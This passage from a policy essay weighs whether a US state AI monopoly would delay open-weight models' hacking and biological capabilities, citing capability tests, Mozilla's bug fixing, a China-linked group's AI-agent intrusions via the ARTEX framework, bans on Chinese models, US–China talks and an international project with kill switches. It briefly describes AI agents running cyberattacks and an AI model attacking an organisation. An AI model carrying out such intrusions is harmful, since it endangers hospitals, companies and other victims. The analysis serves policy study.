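| Project three months faster | October 2027 | 10 months | August 2028 | 3 months |
| Project three months slower | April 2028 | 10 months | February 2029 | 9 months |
| Project six months faster, open developers unaffected | July 2027 | 10 months | May 2028 | None |

In the last case the lag grows from four months to ten, but only because the project gets the capability six months earlier. The public still gets it in the same month as it would have without a monopoly. Defenders would have the extra six months to prepare if the project let them use its model. So a longer lag can mean a later public release, an earlier warning for defenders, or some of each. To keep a capability from the public for longer, a monopoly has to slow the open developers down.

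If a state project were slow enough, a foreign developer could reach a capability first and publish it, and there would be no lag.

Nobody has measured how much a monopoly would lengthen the lag, and the six months in the example is only an illustration. Foreign developers could no longer train their models on answers from the newest American models, which would slow them, but falling training costs would help them catch up.

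It would also be hard to tell afterwards whether the monopoly had worked. Researchers measure the lag from a closed model's release, so they need to know that the model exists and how well it performs. Suppose the project finished a model in January and told nobody, and a Chinese company published an equally strong one in May. Outsiders would think the Chinese model had come first. Officials would know about the four-month lead, but hospitals and software companies would have had no warning that such a model was coming. The project could avoid this by letting an independent body test its models and publish the scores, though it might not want rivals to know how far ahead it was.

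### Has an open model matched Claude Mythos Preview?

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations. AISI counts the model's hacking results among the largest jumps it has seen since it began testing in 2023. If open models trail by four to seven months, one should have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026.

The published tests suggest that none had done so by the start of December, at least on complete attacks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second simulated network, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

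Kimi K3 was the strongest open candidate in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The two institutes also tested it on 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 on average.

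GLM-5.3, from August, came closer. Z.ai reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and Axios reports that this was better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It did much worse at turning flaws into attacks. On ExploitBench, the same Chrome test, Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78% for Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview, according to a summary by Tabbit. Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 is where closed models were in about January or February, before Mythos Preview. AISI had already placed the weaker GLM-5.2 level with a February model on short tasks, so the two methods imply different rates of improvement for Z.ai.

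However, the company Vals tested models' security capabilities by having them attack simulated corporate networks, and a DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks, compared with 81% for OpenAI's restricted Daybreak model, according to the Russian site The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. The comparison does not include Mythos Preview, and the models were following multi-step instructions, which may have made the attacks easier.

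The lag for Mythos Preview's full abilities therefore looks like eight months or more, although someone may have matched them without a public test showing it. AISI had warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the April jump. The United States got these months without a monopoly because Anthropic chose to restrict its own model and some Chinese developers weakened theirs.

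### What defenders did with the time

Mozilla, one of the organizations with access to the restricted model Mythos Preview, fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the change partly to more capable models and partly to better ways of directing them and filtering out false alarms.

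Mozilla had also made progress with an ordinary commercial model. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in February, more than all sources combined had reported in any month of 2025. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity and sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users.

This is the best evidence that a head start can be useful, but Firefox is a favourable case because it has a skilled security team and updates itself on most people's computers. Even so, Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, because some users are slow to update. Hospital scanners and factory controllers may run for years without an update, and some of their manufacturers have gone out of business.

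Publishing a fix can also reveal the flaw to attackers. In October, Epoch AI researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's code but not yet sent to users. According to Epoch AI, the model used them to build working attacks on six releases, each costing roughly $1,000 and needing only one click from the victim. A head start therefore has to cover the time programmers take to write fixes and the time users take to install them.

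By that standard, Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights was very short. Z.ai let a few vetted security partners test the model first, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The partners could warn the makers of some vulnerable software, but many users of that software would not have updated it before anyone could download the model.

In *a year to fix security*, the programmer jyn says Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted programmes did a lot of good before Z.ai published GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 with 320 billion parameters. But jyn thinks almost anyone with some savings can now use it to run attacks day and night with hardly any human involvement. Tests of larger open models don't support quite so strong a claim, because those models still failed at many complete attacks on networks with no active defenders.

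A delay would also give governments time to test a new model and decide how to respond. If testers found that it helps with a particular kind of attack, developers elsewhere could remove the relevant material from their training data. The project would have to share its findings for this to work, including with foreign companies it regards as rivals.

### Harm from models that are already open

In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues wrote that there had been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned that this did not prove the models safe. There still seems to have been no such misuse, though attackers have since begun using these models on a large scale.

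On 29 October 2026 CrowdStrike published a report on a China-linked hacking group that it calls Vapor Panda. The group attacked more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries over 11 days, starting on 17 October. The targets included foreign ministries, telephone companies and 19 American organizations in fields such as defence, nuclear power and finance. About 140 of the attacks succeeded, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), though some of those judgments have only moderate confidence. CrowdStrike confirmed that at nine organizations the intruders went further, for example by installing a hidden way back in.

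The group mainly used a DeepSeek model inside ARTEX, a free program that lets a language model operate hacking tools. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* explains that ARTEX gives the model a command line, keeps a shared record of discoveries, and divides an intrusion among several AI agents. A person still chose which of the targets' weak points to pursue and typed instructions in Chinese. A CrowdStrike executive said that a human hacker usually enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could enter more than 1,500. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike's view that such tools will let small teams attack many targets at once.

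The model's low price probably helped. One intrusion used about 1.4 billion input tokens. In AISI's tests, 100 million tokens cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $85 with Claude Opus. At those rates, the intrusion would have cost around $17 with DeepSeek and $1,200 with Claude.

It is unclear whether Vapor Panda ran DeepSeek from downloaded weights or paid for access to someone's servers. If it paid, the host could have closed its account, which would make the case weaker evidence against open weights. ARTEX can also use models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the group used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. Vapor Panda has been active since 2021, so it could hack without AI, but CrowdStrike had not seen it use such tools before.

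Criminals use ARTEX as well. Google's researchers have seen extortion groups using it since late August, though they have no evidence of hacking without a human in control. Its developer withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but copies are still circulating.

A longer lag might have postponed attacks like these but would not have prevented them. An American monopoly would have delayed this one only by slowing DeepSeek's progress.

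### Whether secrecy would disarm defenders

Supporters of open models object that secrecy would also deprive defenders of the models, and cite Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 against the OpenAI model that attacked it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. In the same article, Papadatos, who opposes publishing dangerous capabilities, calls this overstated. He argues that a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

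Both have a point. Delangue's argument applies to companies with skilled security staff, but most of the damage from a newly released hacking model would probably fall on organizations without them. A small hospital would gain little from the weights of a trillion-parameter model. It needs its software suppliers to have used such a model several months earlier.

Restricted access can provide that, but somebody has to choose who gets it. Z.ai has criticized Anthropic's approach, arguing that small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software should have strong defensive tools too, Baptista and Chen of Reuters report. Much commercial software depends on code written by such volunteers, so leaving them out would weaken even the companies that have access. Price also matters to defenders who want to test their own networks every day. In the Vals tests, an attack cost $2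 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol.

A government project would have a further conflict of interest. Intelligence agencies want some flaws to stay open so that they can use them. The NSA, for example, kept the flaw that EternalBlue exploits to itself for years. A state laboratory that found thousands of new flaws would face the same temptation. If it told software makers about only some of them, the lag would protect the public much less than one would expect from its length.

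A monopoly's delay would be worth having only if the project shared its model with defenders quickly and widely, even though doing so would increase the risk of leaks.

### Dangers that a delay does little about

Extra time is least useful when defenders can't finish their preparations within it. Biological weapons may be the most serious example. Software companies can send out a fix overnight, but even with exceptionally fast development, Western regulators authorized their first COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Before an attack, nobody would know which disease to make a vaccine for, so defenders would have to rely on general measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling masks and improving ventilation. Six months might be enough to tighten the screening, but the rest would take years.

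Open models already have weaker safeguards on biological questions than closed ones. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with. If a later open model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, a six-month delay would mostly postpone the risk.

Some harms have no technical fix that could be developed during a delay. For example, people cannot install a software update that stops others from putting their faces in fake sexual images. Releasing a better image model later would spare some victims for a while and give lawmakers time to pass better laws, but the abuse would begin again once the model was public.

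A delay in public release also does little to limit governments that have strong models of their own. A Chinese intelligence agency does not have to wait for a Chinese company to publish its weights. An American agency would have the project's model from the first day, so the delay would not limit what it could do with the model.

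## Bans on use and an agreement with China

A monopoly would only postpone foreign releases, so the US government would need other measures to do more. It could ban the use of foreign models inside the United States, or agree with Beijing to keep the most dangerous weights private in both countries. In the summer of 2026 Washington considered several bans and adopted only the narrowest. It has since opened talks with China about AI risks, but apparently not about open weights.

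### The summer debate over Chinese models

Senator Josh Hawley proposed the broadest ban in 2025, after DeepSeek's rise. According to Just Security, his bill on decoupling from Chinese AI would forbid importing any model, including open ones, from China or exporting any to it. The export ban could matter as much as the import ban, because people in China can download anything on a public site, so an American company that published a model would presumably be exporting it there. Congress has not passed the bill.

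That same year, the Commerce Department drafted narrower rules to protect American supply chains from Chinese open models. Advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked the rules, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, which relays reporting by Axios.

Kimi K3 reopened the question of bans. On 22 July 2026 Kratsios accused Moonshot of building it by distilling Claude Fable on an industrial scale. Within hours Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". The Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to the organizations on it, was also under consideration. Senior officials also discussed barring American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese developers, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, based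 on a New York Times report. For a time the White House leaned towards banning particular models.

The newspaper reported that OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions, while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta campaigned against them. OpenAI seems to have been on both sides. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* says the company signed Nvidia's open letter against premature restrictions while privately lobbying for curbs on Chinese models. The administration then backed off and turned to making American models more competitive.

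*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October Commerce had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. A listing would have done little to stop Americans using a company's open models. Zhipu was already on the list when it published GLM-5.2, and Americans could still download the model.

Only the government's own use changed much. On 24 July the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove the ones they had. The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's. Contractors must make a reasonable inquiry into what they and their subcontractors use. They must report any DeepSeek product within three business days of finding it, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). Crowell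 & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that the Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued narrower orders. All of these orders are about DeepSeek, so a contractor could apparently switch to Kimi K3.

### Who would feel a ban

*Where the Weight Lies* (Jennifer Tridgell, Chinmayi Sharma and John Speed Meyers, 2026) covers what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement one. The answers depend largely on who the ban applies to.

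| What the ban covers | Whom officials could check | What an attacker abroad could still do | What lawful users would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading | Hugging Face and other American sites, but very few individuals | Download the model and attack American targets | Models they can study, alter and run privately |
| Business use | Large or regulated companies | The same | Cheap models and the products built on them |
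| Federal use | Agencies and their contractors | The same | Fairly little, since agencies can buy American models |
| Hosting by American cloud companies | A small number of firms | Use a host in another country, or their own servers | Access to large models without buying hardware |

Most of these bans would not hinder a foreign attacker. In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An American rule about downloads or government purchases would not have affected that attacker.

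The bans on use are meant to protect Americans from the models they use. Homeland Security justified its DeepSeek order by citing the risks of spying, malware, and government data reaching China. Those may be good reasons, but such an order does very little for someone who wants a monopoly to keep dangerous weights from terrorists.

A download ban comes closer to that aim. MacCarthy argues in Tech Policy Press that bans on guns have made people safer even though some criminals ignore them. He adds that anyone seeking outlawed weights would need a platform like Hugging Face, or servers from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that a US ban can reach all of these. His argument is right about casual users but much less convincing about a capable criminal group, because it overlooks Alibaba's ModelScope, peer-to-peer sharing and the copies people already have. Officials would probably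 catch individual downloaders only while investigating them for something else.

To enforce a ban on business use, inspectors would have to find the models. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and Anysphere built the flagship model of its Cursor programming tool on one from Moonshot, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The House committees compare this use of Chinese models with that of Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which American carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. Models are harder to find than radios on masts, because a company can download a model once, retrain it, rename it and sell it inside another product. Fine-tuning usually leaves most of a model's weights nearly unchanged, so an inspector could often recognize the original, but only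 if the company handed over its weights.

Start-ups would bear much of the harm from a ban on Chinese models. In July the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies signed a letter calling the loss of foreign models "a tax on intelligence", since foreign competitors would keep using them. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* reports that the letter cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders in Y Combinator's network said open-weight models powered their products. The survey comes from people arguing for access, and start-ups in that network are not typical businesses. Even so, start-ups would lose more under a monopoly, because American open releases at the frontier would end too. They would then depend on whatever the project chose to sell.

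Defenders would also lose a fallback for times when hosted models block their work, as happened to Hugging Face in July.

### Rules for hosting companies

The Manhattan Institute notes that Amazon, Microsoft and specialist firms such as Together AI and Fireworks run Chinese models for customers. Most of those customers don't own the hardware to run the largest models. A rule binding only these hosts would therefore affect many users, and officials would need to inspect only a few companies, which have known addresses, billing records and a lot of money to lose.

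Courts would probably also be more willing to uphold such a rule. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) opposes banning open models but thinks restrictions on services and transactions have the best chance of surviving judicial review.

The government could regulate the use of Chinese models without banning them. Among other options, the administration considered an executive order imposing security requirements and liability on American companies that host these models. A host can see who opens an account, how they pay, and whether thousands of similar requests arrive through proxies. Stout makes this point about American developers whose models other companies distil, but it applies equally to companies that run somebody else's weights. If hosts were required to look for attacks and close the accounts responsible, honest customers could keep using the model.

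A complete hosting ban would discard that information. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, expects officials to create enough regulatory risk that banks and similar companies avoid Chinese models. But he warns that scaring off the biggest cloud companies would "drive startups to sketchier providers". His warning is a little more persuasive because OpenAI competes with these models and might gain from a ban.

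Rules for hosts have three large gaps:

1. Foreign hosts. Moonshot can sell access from its own servers in China, and a company in Singapore or Europe can run the same files. Washington could obstruct payments to them, but a spy agency or a criminal group paying in cryptocurrency would not care much.
2. Small models. A model that fits on a gaming computer needs no host, and such models trail the frontier by only about a year.
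3. Private servers. A company can buy a suitable machine. A customer can also rent a bare server and load the weights without telling the owner, who would have to inspect customers' work to find out.

Such rules therefore work best against people who want a convenient service and worst against organized groups with some money. People worried about catastrophic misuse have roughly that second group in mind.

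### The talks with Beijing

American rules can't stop a Chinese company from publishing, but the Chinese government can. The two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*).

At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed on what the American side calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Bessent said later discussions could cover autonomous agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The spread of weapons capabilities is the topic most relevant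 to open weights, because publishing a capable model is one way it could happen.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that even the warning channel would require both governments to first make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most that current relations between the two countries allow.

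Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that they agreed neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement but gives few details. Neither account mentions open weights, and the dialogue does not seem to have met separately by the end of the month. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, also on 19 November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety.

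### What a mutual limit would contain

A limit on publishing weights is therefore still hypothetical. A workable one would probably need these parts:

1. A threshold based on agreed tests of hacking and biological ability, which testers would run after trying to remove the model's safeguards. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for when developers may release an advanced model, so negotiators would have to write one.
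2. A promise by each government to stop everyone under its jurisdiction from publishing weights above the threshold, including retrained versions of older models.
3. A few weeks' notice of any large release, with the test results.
4. Removal of prohibited weights from sites under each government's jurisdiction, such as Hugging Face and ModelScope.
5. A procedure for leaks and suspected violations, for which the new incident channel might serve.
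6. Regular revision, because an ability may stop being dangerous once defenders have prepared for it.

Publication is much easier to check than most things governments promise each other. Each government can watch the main sites, download any large new model and test it within days, without asking permission, whereas inspectors counting hidden warheads need access to military bases. But by then everyone else can download the model too, so the agreement would have to work by deterrence. Trade penalties would make more sense than a threat to publish a dangerous model in return, which would only add to the harm.

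A government could also cheat by posting weights anonymously and calling it a leak. Investigators can often tell when a file derives from a model they have already seen, but they would have nothing to compare an unreleased model with. A developer might publish a model just below the threshold and, separately, training data that would raise it past that level. An agreement that covered such data would limit much more of ordinary scientific exchange.

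Secret transfers are harder to detect than publication. Neither government could see the other give an encrypted drive to an ally, an intelligence service or a favoured company. Each side also wouldn't learn from a limit on publication how strong a model the other had kept for itself. These gaps matter a great deal to military planners but less to someone trying to keep weights from criminals, though criminals could still get the weights if an ally guarded its copy badly.

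Hardware checks would also make an illegally published model harder to run at scale. Gomes proposes chips that run large jobs only with a valid authorization. But China is developing its own chips, and each government would suspect the other's chips of containing hidden controls. Both would have to accept a design that outsiders could inspect, and agreeing on one will take longer than agreeing on a list of tests.

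The American and Chinese governments both have some reason to want a limit on open models, because Chinese banks and hospitals are vulnerable to the same models as American ones. Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* reports that in July Beijing considered limiting the spread of Chinese open models abroad, while Washington considered limiting their use in the United States. Beijing has since proposed licences for its largest models, and some Chinese companies have weakened their models' hacking abilities.

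However, China would give up more users and influence than the United States under such an agreement, because Chinese developers publish the strongest open models, while American companies would go on selling access to closed ones. Beijing would probably ask for something in return, most obviously chips, but Washington tightened the chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting. A limit confined to biological weapons and fully automated cyberattacks therefore looks more achievable than one covering every frontier model.

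### An international project

Some people would go further and share the monopoly between countries. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a detailed version, with the caveat that its specifics are almost certainly wrong. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. All members would ban frontier training outside it.

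The United States would hold 52% of the votes, which is enough for most decisions. Releasing weights would require a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block any release, because the others would hold only 48% of the votes, but it could not order one alone.

The proposal would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds agreed. Secret sharing, a standard cryptographic method, could divide the key this way. With nine founders and a threshold of six, a computer picks a random polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the key, and gives each founder its value at a different nonzero point. Any six founders can combine their values to recover the polynomial, and so the key, while five can learn nothing about the key from theirs.

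This protects the weights in storage, but chips need decrypted weights to run the model, so a host country that seized the data centre might be able to copy them. Forethought would therefore give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the project's data centres. A switch could stop the model from running there, but it could not retrieve a copy that had already been taken elsewhere.

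The plan's offer to outsiders is its most useful part for controlling open weights. A country that stopped training frontier models would be "in good standing" and would receive cheap access to the project's models, a share of its equity, trade in AI products and a promise not to use AI against its sovereignty. Countries that did not stop would lose AI-related trade. France is not among the founders, so these terms might persuade it to restrain Mistral. China could join later, and the proposal leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make that easier. If China refused, its companies could keep publishing open weights, as they could under an American monopoly.

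An agreement with a different aim could also end strong open releases. For instance, a treaty that halted frontier training everywhere would leave no new frontier models to release. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says that a few AI safety proposals are incompatible with open weights, though their supporters treat that as collateral damage. It also says that most safety organizations have stayed quietly neutral on open weights.

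### Whether an agreement needs a monopoly

Governments could adopt nearly all the measures described here while leaving AI companies in private hands. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If such a law covered open weights, Washington could promise Beijing that no American company could lawfully publish models above the threshold. China has many competing developers, and its government can stop them from publishing, so it would have little reason to insist that the United States nationalize its AI companies.

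Supporters of a monopoly can reply that a state which controls its developers makes a more credible promise. A start-up might challenge a publication ban under the First Amendment, and if a judge suspended the ban, the United States could break its promise even if the government wanted to keep it. A state laboratory can keep its weights private. Chinese officials also recently saw the White House consider restrictions on Chinese models and drop them after a few weeks of lobbying. If no private frontier companies were left, there would be fewer lobbyists to press the White House to change its policy.

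The argument about the courts has some force, although even a monopoly would need a publication rule for Americans who post models they didn't train. The rest of the reply is weaker, because a president who can order a laboratory to keep its weights private can also order it to release them. A secretive project would also be harder for Beijing to monitor than several companies with customers, rivals and staff who change jobs. That hardly matters for a promise not to publish, because anyone can check online whether it has been kept. It would matter a great deal if the two governments wanted to limit what they build in private, because a monopoly could make the American promise harder to believe.
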